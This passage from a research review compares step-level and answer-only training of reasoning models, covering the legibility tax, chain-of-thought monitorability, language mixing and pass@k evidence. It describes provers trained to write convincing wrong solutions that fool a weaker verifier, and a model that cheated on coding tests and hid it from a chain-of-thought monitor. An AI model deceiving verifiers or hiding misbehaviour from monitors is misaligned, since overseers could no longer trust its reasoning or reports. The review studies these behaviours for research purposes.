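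Researchers would have to count how often each method appears in the labels, because a method that seems unfamiliar to them might be common there. Experts or Lean would confirm that every step was valid. The familiar and unfamiliar solutions would also need similar wording, step sizes and lengths. *CoLD* (2025) finds that PRMs give longer steps higher scores regardless of the quality of the reasoning, so an unfamiliar solution could score lower just because its steps are short.

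Each solution would also need a flawed version, because otherwise a judge that accepted everything would appear perfectly fair to new methods. With both versions, the researchers could tell whether a judge rejected unfamiliar steps because it saw no reason to trust them, or accepted them because it couldn't tell valid steps from flawed ones.

The test doesn't need to be large. If a judge accepted 98% of familiar steps and 85% of unfamiliar ones, about 70 steps of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If the judge accepted 95% of unfamiliar steps, nearly 600 of each would be needed. Both figures assume that the judge's decisions are independent, so steps from the same solution would add less information. Finding valid solutions that are unfamiliar would probably be harder than scoring them.

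A second stage would use the same judges to train models that already produce both methods occasionally. If the rare method became less common under step rewards than under outcome rewards, even where it was more accurate, this would show the effect that critics of process supervision predict. If it became equally common under both, the judges' false rejections would have done little harm, even if benchmarks had found many of them.

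## What readable reasoning has cost in measured accuracy

When developers made models' reasoning easier to read or check, the models lost between zero and about 35 percentage points of accuracy. The largest losses come from experiments in which the same text had to solve the problem and convince a weaker reader. Nobody has measured the related loss that occurs when judges reject a model's unfamiliar steps.

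### The prover-verifier game

The best-known figure comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school maths problems and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge them. Both belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the main runs, the verifier's pre-training used about a thousandth as much computing as the prover's, so the verifier stood in for a person checking the work of a more capable system.

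The prover plays one of two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Each round of training has three stages:

1. The verifier studies a mixture of right and wrong solutions and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover trains against that verifier in both roles.
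3. The team adds the prover's new solutions, including the deceptive ones, to the verifier's training data and starts again with fresh copies of both models.

As the fake solutions become subtler over several rounds, the verifier gets better at detecting them. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that a weak reader can tell apart from good fakes.

The reward itself shows why accuracy might suffer. In the version that worked best, the team compared each solution's verifier score with the average for other attempts at the same problem. A solution at or below the average got −1, whether it was right or wrong. A solution above the average earned its margin if the answer suited the prover's role, and lost the same amount if it didn't. With made-up scores, the helpful prover's rewards look like this:

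| Solution | Verifier score compared with the average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and very convincing | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong but slightly convincing | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Right but slightly unconvincing | −0.4 | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier scores low therefore gets a lower reward than an incorrect one that it scores fairly high. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that always ranked the helpful prover's correct solutions above its incorrect ones, but the verifier then didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspected that the helpful and sneaky solutions had come to differ in style, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the maths.

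For comparison, the team trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and ended up "largely unintelligible". Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in this training. They found the helpful prover's final solutions as easy to judge as those the model wrote before either kind of training.

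The helpful prover was much more accurate than that starting model, but less accurate than the prover trained only on answers. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the helpful prover's accuracy as 60% and the other prover's as 80%. Researchers call this gap a legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct.

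Kirchner and colleagues think their measurement may overstate the accuracy lost to readability, because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. A developer could instead let one model reason freely and have another write the explanation. The verifier's size also mattered. When it was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read, and when it was 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable and the prover was weak.

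The 20-point difference is weak evidence about whether judges suppress new methods. The verifier scored whole solutions, not steps, and was trained on labels that depended only on the final answer. Grade-school problems have fairly standard solutions, so an unusual method had little opportunity to help.

### One model to solve and another to explain

Kim and Lee tested using separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter solver with rewards based on its answers and froze it. They then trained a translator to rewrite each solution in a form that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check.

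The translator must keep the solver's answer, even when that answer is wrong. A more convincing translation earns more reward when the answer is right, but an especially convincing one loses reward when the answer is wrong. A sneaky translator, which is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, still tries to fool the verifier.

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
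| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained to solve and convince | 22.3% |

The solver and the translated version differ in accuracy by about one problem. The design almost guarantees this, because the translator only has to copy the answer, and it did so 99.8% of the time. Making the translation easy to check is harder. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and better organised, but they didn't test them on human readers.

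The 22.3% probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by making reasoning readable. The single prover wrote its proof without a chain of thought first, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They also used small models and tested them only on grade-school maths.

A translator answers part of the critics' complaint, because the solver trains on answers alone and no judge can discourage it from using an unfamiliar method. But Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, so the translator could give a textbook argument for something the solver found in a completely different way. That doesn't matter much in mathematics, where a valid proof is valid however someone found it, but it matters a great deal when the reader wants to know why an AI agent chose an action.

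### DeepSeek's reward for using one language

DeepSeek tried a milder constraint when it trained R1. It added the share of chain-of-thought words in the target language directly to the other rewards. If a right answer is worth 1 and the target language is English, a right answer earns 2.0 when the chain of thought is all English and 1.9 when a tenth of its words are Chinese. Training will therefore favour dropping the Chinese unless this lowers the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. A reward this strong could reduce accuracy a lot if mixing languages were essential to the reasoning.

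Keeping reasoning readable reduced accuracy very little in DeepSeek's test, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for consistent language. The model mixed languages more and more without the reward, but its language stayed consistent with it. The reward left maths scores about the same and coding scores slightly lower. *DeepSeek-R1* presents these results only as a chart. The model had already learned from the human-style examples used for R1, so the test shows only the effect of keeping reasoning readable once it already is. Making R1-Zero's reasoning readable might reduce accuracy more.

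DeepSeek also published scores for each stage of R1's development, which allow a rougher comparison with R1-Zero:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after human-style examples | R1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a US maths competition | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese maths olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
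| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The large drop between the first two columns doesn't isolate the effect of human-style reasoning, because the second column shows a different model, not a readable version of R1-Zero. That model had learned from a few thousand examples and had not yet had R1's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples.

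The final R1 is better than R1-Zero at programming and slightly better on AIME, but it is 9.3 points worse on the Chinese olympiad and 4.3 points worse on the science questions. Those two gaps fit DeepSeek's hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning limit a model, but they could also be due to R1-Zero's longer training, which took 101,000 GPU-hours compared with 41,000 for R1. R1 also trained on writing and other general tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of readability on accuracy.

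### Forcing bilingual models into one language

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found a clear loss in a more direct experiment. The researchers gave 500 MATH problems in Chinese to QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that works in Chinese and English. It mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses and switched about seven times per problem on average. When the researchers blocked English words as the model wrote, so that it had to reason in Chinese, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems. A drop that large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0017).

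Some of the language switches were useful. In one Chinese solution, the model used the English word "undefined" for a division by zero. The word is one token (the unit of text that a model reads and writes), while the Chinese alternatives are two tokens and more ambiguous. The model also tended to switch languages completely when it was stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

The result reversed on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam, where the model did better in Chinese alone than when it could switch freely. The team suggests the model is better at these questions in Chinese but switches to English out of habit. They also trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help. Using it to block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.62 points on MATH and 2.92 points on the exam questions, though the gains varied a lot between test splits.

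The 5.6-point loss is probably larger than a developer would see in practice. QwQ had learned to reason with both languages available, and the experiment blocked one without further training. In DeepSeek's test, the model could adapt during training, and its maths scores barely changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking words may itself harm performance.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the reader's language. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Wang, Lange and colleagues gave three models logic puzzles in six languages and restricted the script they could reason in. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, the models lost little accuracy when they had to use the puzzle's own script. On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, they did worst in the puzzle's own script. Making the models reason in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy on the Hindi puzzles by 44%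 to 115% in relative terms.

An English speaker may therefore get readable reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy, while a Hindi speaker has to choose between a chain of thought in Hindi script and a much better chance of a right answer. This difference seems to come from the models' training data, which is mostly English and Chinese. More training in Hindi might reduce the loss.

### Stronger models and weaker readers

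If accurate reasoning is naturally hard to follow, the most accurate models should be the least helpful to weaker readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* looked for this pattern in 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models. It gave two small models increasingly long portions of each chain and asked them to finish the problem. A chain scored higher the more often the small models answered correctly, averaged across these portions.

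Accuracy was negatively correlated with usefulness to the small models (−0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length). GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate at 81% but ranked 11th for usefulness. A small monitor was also worse at identifying GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes on maths problems than those of the less accurate GPT-OSS-20B.

The pattern has big exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking tied for third in accuracy but ranked first in usefulness, while Magistral-Small ranked seventh in accuracy and last in usefulness. The rank correlation between the 12 models' overall accuracy and usefulness scores is only about −0.17. The study's confidence interval, −0.42 to −0.36, is far too narrow to reflect the uncertainty of comparing just 12 models.

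The correlation also does not show that making a model's reasoning more useful to weak readers would make the model less accurate. The 12 models come from different developers and differ in size, data and training methods, any of which could affect both scores. Nobody trained the same model with and without a reward for usefulness. The study had no human readers, and what helps a model with a billion parameters may not help a person.

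In the same paper, a PRM's scores had almost no correlation with how useful the reasoning was to the small models. Training a model to score highly with this PRM would therefore not necessarily make its reasoning easier for a weaker reader to use.

### Paying with computation

A developer can sometimes get readable reasoning by using more computing power instead of giving up accuracy. To do this, the developer replaces a large model with a smaller, slightly less capable one that reasons for longer. OpenAI calls the extra computation the "monitorability tax".

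The computing needed to write a chain of thought is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the length of the text. In an invented example, a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and one with 20 billion needs 8,000, so the smaller model uses 1.6 times as much computing. The ratio would be different for each task. Using the smaller model doesn't require a judge to approve any steps, but the developer gives up any method that only the larger model could have found. OpenAI compared ways of using models, so its results don't show how much accuracy a model would lose if its training rewarded readability.

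Developers often make the opposite trade and train models to reason in fewer words, which is cheaper but can leave out what a monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, from October 2026, tested a way to repair this damage. For each problem $x$, the model writes several chains of thought $c_1, \dots, c_n$, each followed by an output $y_i$. Its reward depends on how much better its own chain of thought predicts the output than the whole group does on average:

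$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log p(y_i \mid x, c_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, c_k)\right)\right]$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose that, out of four chains of thought, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and almost zero after the other three. The average is 0.2, so the reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the reward is zero, because the particular chain doesn't help predict the answer. A separate penalty limits changes in which outputs follow a given chain of thought, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

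The reward does not depend on whether a step looks right, so an unfamiliar method can receive as much reward as a familiar one if the text makes the output predictable.

In the main test, 200 updates of training for brevity lowered GPT-OSS-120B's monitorability score on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. An AI judge gave the scores, based on whether the reasoning was readable and complete. Further training with the new reward recovered 56.3% of the loss in score while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. The method worked less well on AIME problems, where it recovered 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the reduction. Accuracy on AIME and on a broad knowledge test stayed the same or improved.

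Another test used a smaller model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide it. At first, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught 1.4% of the cheating. After training with the reward and the penalty, the monitor caught 37.4%, and the model wrote more correct programs than it did under the other methods compared. With the reward alone, the monitor caught 54.5%, but it also raised many more false alarms, and the model wrote far fewer correct programs. So training too hard for monitorability can still reduce accuracy.

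### Whether answer-only training makes reasoning unreadable at all

Developers have reason to give up some accuracy for readability because training on answers alone can leave reasoning hard to read. The evidence for this comes mainly from the prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained on answers alone and from R1-Zero, whose readability DeepSeek describes as poor. DeepSeek also found R1's output during development "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", and removed mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code before using the chains of thought as training data.

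Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found almost no problem with the legibility or coverage of chains of thought from five released reasoning models. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the chains of thought on hard questions for legibility (whether a person could follow them) and coverage (whether they included all the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

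| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

When the team rewrote good chains of thought in an invented language or scrambled the words, the legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50%, so the rater wasn't simply generous. A second rater gave similar results for the five models.

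The studies on the two sides tested different things. R1's training included human-style examples and a language reward, so its 99.2% shows that a developer can produce readable reasoning, not that answer-only training does so by itself. Emmons and colleagues also rated only chains of thought that led to right answers, because a confused model may write badly for reasons unrelated to transparency. But human judges in the prover-verifier study had the most trouble with problems the model couldn't reliably solve. Those judges had 45 seconds, while the AI rater had no such limit and was instructed not to penalise length.

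A chain of thought can also be readable without helping a weaker reader much. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility here but ranked 11th of 12 when small models tried to continue its reasoning.

Language mixing is also hard to measure. Li, Xin and colleagues found that R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account suggests. But they always took the model's most likely next token, and R1-Zero might mix languages more when it samples tokens at random, as it does in training. When R1-Zero switched languages, it also wrote for longer in the other language than R1 did.

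Answer-only training made reasoning unreadable in the prover-verifier study. The 2025 ratings show that released models could still write readable chains of thought after their full training, at least when they got the answer right. The ratings don't separate the effect of outcome rewards on readability from the effects of human examples, language rewards and other training.

### The measurements side by side

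These studies use different models, tasks and definitions of readability, so their costs can't be averaged into a single figure.

| Setting | Constraint | Measured cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, GPT-4 family (Kirchner and colleagues) | One model must be right and convince a small verifier | About 20 points | The same text serves as working and explanation |
| Grade-school maths, 7-billion-parameter model (Kim and Lee) | The same | 34.7 points | No chain of thought before the proof |
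| The same maths problems (Kim and Lee) | A translator rewrites a free solver's work | 0.1 points | No human readers, and only the final answers have to match |
| Maths and coding, 7-billion-parameter model (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Reward for using one language | Little or none in maths, slight in coding | The model already had human-style training |
| R1 compared with R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Human-style examples, language reward and general training | From a 9.3-point loss to a 15.9-point gain on the four tests above | Many other differences, including far less computing for R1 |
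| Maths in Chinese, QwQ-32B-Preview (Li and colleagues) | No English words | 5.6 points on MATH, but a gain on exam questions | The model had no chance to adapt |
| Logic puzzles in six languages (Wang and colleagues) | Reasoning in the puzzle's own script | Little for English, French and Chinese, large for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese | One kind of puzzle, and no chance to adapt |
| Twelve open models (*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*) | None | Correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness to weak models | Few models, and no test of cause |
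| Repairing shortened reasoning (*Monitorability Is Trainable*) | Reward for reasoning that predicts the output | No loss of accuracy reported, but 18% to 28% of the savings in length | An AI judge scored readability, and the original damage was small |
| Small models compared with large ones (OpenAI) | A smaller model reasons for longer | More computing and a slight loss of ability | No training for readability |

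## Whether answer-only training finds methods people would not

Step approval prevents a model from finding a new method only if the model would have found it without step approval. Programs that play Go have found methods that people had not. It is less clear whether language models do, because they start with a great deal of human reasoning learned from text.

### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared it with a network of the same design trained to predict moves in human games. On a set of professional games, the human-trained network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of training and 51.3% for a larger version after 40 days. But AlphaGo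 Zero played much better, and it beat the human-trained network within its first 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favor previously unknown variations. After 47 hours of training, for example, it most often played a corner invasion common among professionals, but it later replaced this with a new version. It also learned about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, much later in its training than human beginners do in theirs.

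The comparison shows that training a program to win works better than training it to imitate professionals. Critics of process supervision need a slightly different comparison, with training on professionals' approval. Approval is less restrictive than imitation, so a program trained on it might have done much better than one trained to copy.

AlphaGo Master learned first from human games and then from self-play, and it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. Starting from human examples did not keep it at a human level once its reward depended on winning, which counts against the strongest form of DeepSeek's hypothesis that human examples cap what a model can learn. However, its sister program AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, and Google DeepMind (2017) attributed Zero's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

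### Why Go is a favourable case

AlphaGo Zero was programmed with the complete rules of Go, so it could compute the exact result of any sequence of moves. Every game ended with a clear winner, and the program could play as many games as its computers allowed. It played 4.9 million games in the three-day training run and 29 million in the 40-day run.

Self-play also gives a useful signal to a player with no skill, because every game has a winner. By contrast, a language model that fails all 16 of its attempts at a problem learns nothing from them, because every score equals the group's average.

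AlphaGo Zero's network learned from individual moves as well as final results. Before each move, the program simulated 1,600 continuations, which usually led it to a much stronger move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to copy the results of this search. No person approved the moves, but the network had a target for each one, which gave it more feedback than a language model gets in answer-only training.

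Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point to another difference in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, including passing, while there are so many possible texts that a language model starting from random words would almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore begin with a base model, which has already learned to predict human text. This makes success possible, but attempts that stray far from human text are usually nonsense and earn nothing, so training may keep the model close to what it already writes.

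### What R1-Zero developed

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known attempt to repeat the success of AlphaGo Zero in language. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its chains of thought grew much longer. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model began to check its work, reflect on it and try alternative approaches, although this training included no examples of reasoning to copy.

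In one case, the model was solving $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x$. It squared both sides twice, reached an equation containing $x^4$, and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the beginning and squared both sides again. The restart is more striking than the algebra that followed, which was the same as before.

Teachers already tell students to check their work, reflect and try something else. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's base model wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) lists several other studies that found reflection or self-correction in base models. It also mentions a report of self-verification emerging during answer-only training of a trillion-parameter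 model, but without a measurement of how often the base model already did it.

These behaviours therefore look like familiar habits that the model learned to use more. That could still explain a large gain, since a model that catches its own mistakes will get many more answers right. But a judge would have had little reason to reject these habits, and OpenAI's labelling instructions even allowed a failed attempt to count as Great. R1-Zero may also have used unfamiliar mathematical steps, but DeepSeek's account of the model's new behaviours covers general habits, not particular steps in its solutions.

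### Sampling the base model many times

Yue and colleagues asked whether a base model can already solve the problems that its trained version solves, if it gets enough attempts. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them are right, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

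With two right answers in ten attempts, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 0.53.

A model can improve on one attempt while getting worse on many. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

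The trained model is ten times as accurate, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one run, 450 updates of answer-only training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on its training problems from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On new problems from the same collection, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In another comparison, a base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all among those 23.

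Some researchers conclude that current training makes models better at finding solutions that were already within reach. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a small example using 29 grade-school maths problems. A base model got them wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got them right after training. When the base model drew its tokens at random, it solved each of them within 64 attempts, and about 23.5% of its attempts succeeded.

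Lucky guesses could make a base model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's chains of thought for the seven AIME 2024 problems it had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They found valid reasoning for five and none for one, and left out one unclear case. Programming problems, where guessing rarely passes the tests, showed the same overall pattern.

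If answer-only training mostly selects from what the base model already writes, step approval has few new methods to block. The drop in pass@256 also shows that a model can lose methods even when no judge checks its steps, because training makes the most common successful approach crowd out rarer ones. Imitation, unlike answer-only training, did extend what a model could solve. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought beat its base model at every number of attempts. Critics of process supervision would not have predicted this, although the examples it copied came from a model that had itself learned through reinforcement learning.

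But pass@k only measures whether a model solves a problem, so it does not show when a trained model finds a better method for a problem the base model could already solve another way. In the earlier ten-step example, a sceptical judge was most likely to block this kind of improvement.

### How little of the text has to change

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write answers to 120 AIME problems, but replaced its top-ranked next token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This changed about 4% of the text.

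| What wrote the solution | Right on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices at about 4% of positions | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The base model could evidently do most of the work once something else made a few choices for it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an even stronger effect, in which fixing the first two tokens brought a base model close to its trained counterpart. On the AIME problems, fixing a second word added nothing.

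A new method may change only a small share of tokens. In a long proof, the whole idea may be a substitution that takes five tokens to write, and everything after it may be routine. Zhang and colleagues found that the mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so using only a few of the trained model's decisions preserved variety that full training had lost.

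### Experiments on skills the base model lacked

Several groups dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning only selects among methods the base model already has, and one reply is that training may need to run for longer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), ProRL (2025) argues that prolonged training can make a model solve problems that its base model fails even when sampled many times. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus followed by sudden jumps in the share of tasks solved, and interprets the jumps as the discovery of new procedures.

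With an ordinary language model, nobody can be sure that a method was absent from its training text. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on strings of letters. The model learned replacement rules one step at a time. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single target letter, and was rewarded only for ending on the right one. The harder problems needed more single steps than the length limit allowed.

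Before this training, the model solved none of the 32 test problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 updates, and by about 12,500 updates they outnumbered single steps. Training would also have rewarded invalid shortcuts, but most of the ones the model learned were valid. Abdulsalam and colleagues think this is because the algorithm compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages invalid shortcuts that appear more often in failures.

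They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty beyond the length limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. Before this training, the model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required, replacing "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

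This is the strongest evidence here that answer-only training can build a method the model did not have. A judge that approved only single-rule steps would have rejected every shortcut, leaving the hardest problems unsolvable within the length limit. Some PRM training teaches judges to mark down steps that skip ahead. But each valid shortcut can be expanded into rules the judge already knows, so the obstacle would disappear with a longer limit or a judge that expanded shortcuts before checking them.

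Other experiments have found limits to this kind of discovery. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model arithmetic on disguised numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, and others gave the result and asked for the start. The model could work forwards through the operations or backwards from the result. When it had seen both approaches, reinforcement learning taught it which to use, and its accuracy reached at least 95%. When it had seen only one, its accuracy levelled off at about 60% (forwards) or 50% (backwards), and it never developed the other. These runs, of at most 1,000 updates, may have been too short, though the two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

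*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. In that order, they turn 40718 into 07184 and then 37184. Qu trained three small models until they could do each operation almost perfectly, but never showed them a problem that mixed the two. None solved any of 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts. Answer-only training then raised one model's success rate to about 48% but did not improve the other two. Before this training, the model that improved had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems by chance, which gave the algorithm something to reward.

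Answer-only training can find a new method only if the model happens to produce a complete solution with it. If the method works in one attempt in a thousand, a group of 16 attempts will include a success only about 1.6% of the time.

Outside help can supply that first success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models on competition mathematics. Ordinary answer-only training lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. In another version, a stronger model wrote worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability, and reinforcement learning followed. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Because this version combined worked solutions with reinforcement learning, the gain isn't evidence for answer-only training by itself.

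### Three kinds of novelty

When people say a model has found "a new method", they may mean a new answer, a new combination of known steps, or a step that experts can't at first follow. A step judge treats these three cases very differently.

| What is new | How a step judge is likely to see it | Evidence that training on outcomes produces it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Every step is familiar | Strong, for example R1-Zero's rise on AIME |
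| The combination of steps | Each step is familiar, though its purpose may be unclear or it may skip ahead | Good, but mostly from small artificial tasks |
| A step that experts can't at first follow | Probably wrong | Clear in Go, very little for language models |

In the earlier ten-step example, a solution made only of familiar steps passes 82% of the time, even if the answer or the order of the steps is original. If the judge doesn't understand one step and approves it only 10% of the time, the solution passes about 8% of the time. Even if this route always gave the right answer, its expected reward would be 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the familiar route.

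A judge is less likely to reject new combinations of familiar steps than new kinds of step, though it may reject some, but not all, sound steps whose purpose only becomes clear later. There is also more evidence that training produces new combinations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value. The models then solved problems with more numbers and with arrangements of operations they had not seen in training, although some lopsided arrangements remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined maths problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%. All of these solutions use operations that a competent judge would recognise.

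The best evidence that answer-only training can find steps experts can't at first follow still comes from Go. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences show that training on outcomes can go beyond expert knowledge, but a new sequence isn't necessarily hard to understand. The commentators' first reaction to AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol is better evidence that experts would have rejected a good move.

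The language-model experiments could easily have missed valid steps that an expert would object to at first. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a classifier that recognised two strategies they had chosen in advance, and Abdulsalam and colleagues counted a shortcut as valid only if it broke down into known rules. Yue and colleagues read solutions to see whether they were valid, not whether an expert would at first have objected to them. Most of these models were also small, and AI's mathematical results of 2026 went far beyond the problems in these experiments. But even a proof of a famous conjecture may consist entirely of steps that a specialist would accept on first reading, so a new theorem doesn't by itself show that a step judge would have blocked its discovery.

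## Whether checking a step takes the skill to produce it

Step approval seriously limits a model only if judging a step takes nearly as much skill as coming up with it. Otherwise, a judge can recognise good steps they would never have thought of. For many tasks, judging plainly takes much less skill, and computer scientists have a precise account of why. That account only partly fits reasoning in ordinary language.

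### Why checking can be easier

Someone looking for two smaller factors of 8,051 could try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed at the 23rd prime, 83. Someone who already has the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. This difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get larger. A computer can multiply two 300-digit numbers almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover two well-chosen numbers of that size from their product in a practical time.

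A Sudoku solution is also easier to check than to find. A person can confirm a finished grid by checking nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. A puzzle with 51 empty squares leaves about $5 \times 10^{48}$ ways to fill them in. Solving programs avoid trying most of these, but no known method stays fast as the grid grows well beyond 9 × 9.

Computer scientists group such problems into a class called NP. A yes-or-no question $x$ belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate $w$ that a fast program $V$ can check:

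$$x \text{ has the answer yes} \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x, w) = 1$$

Here $|x|$ is the length of the question and $p$ is a fixed polynomial, so the certificate can't be enormously longer than the question. "Fast" means the program's running time also grows no faster than a polynomial. One such question is "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 89?", and 83 is a certificate for it. The class P contains the questions that a fast program can answer without a certificate. Most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ, which would mean some answers are harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it.

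A program such as Lean can check a fully written proof line by line, because each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. The check doesn't depend on why the author chose each line. Finding the proof, however, requires a search, and the number of possible proofs multiplies with every line.

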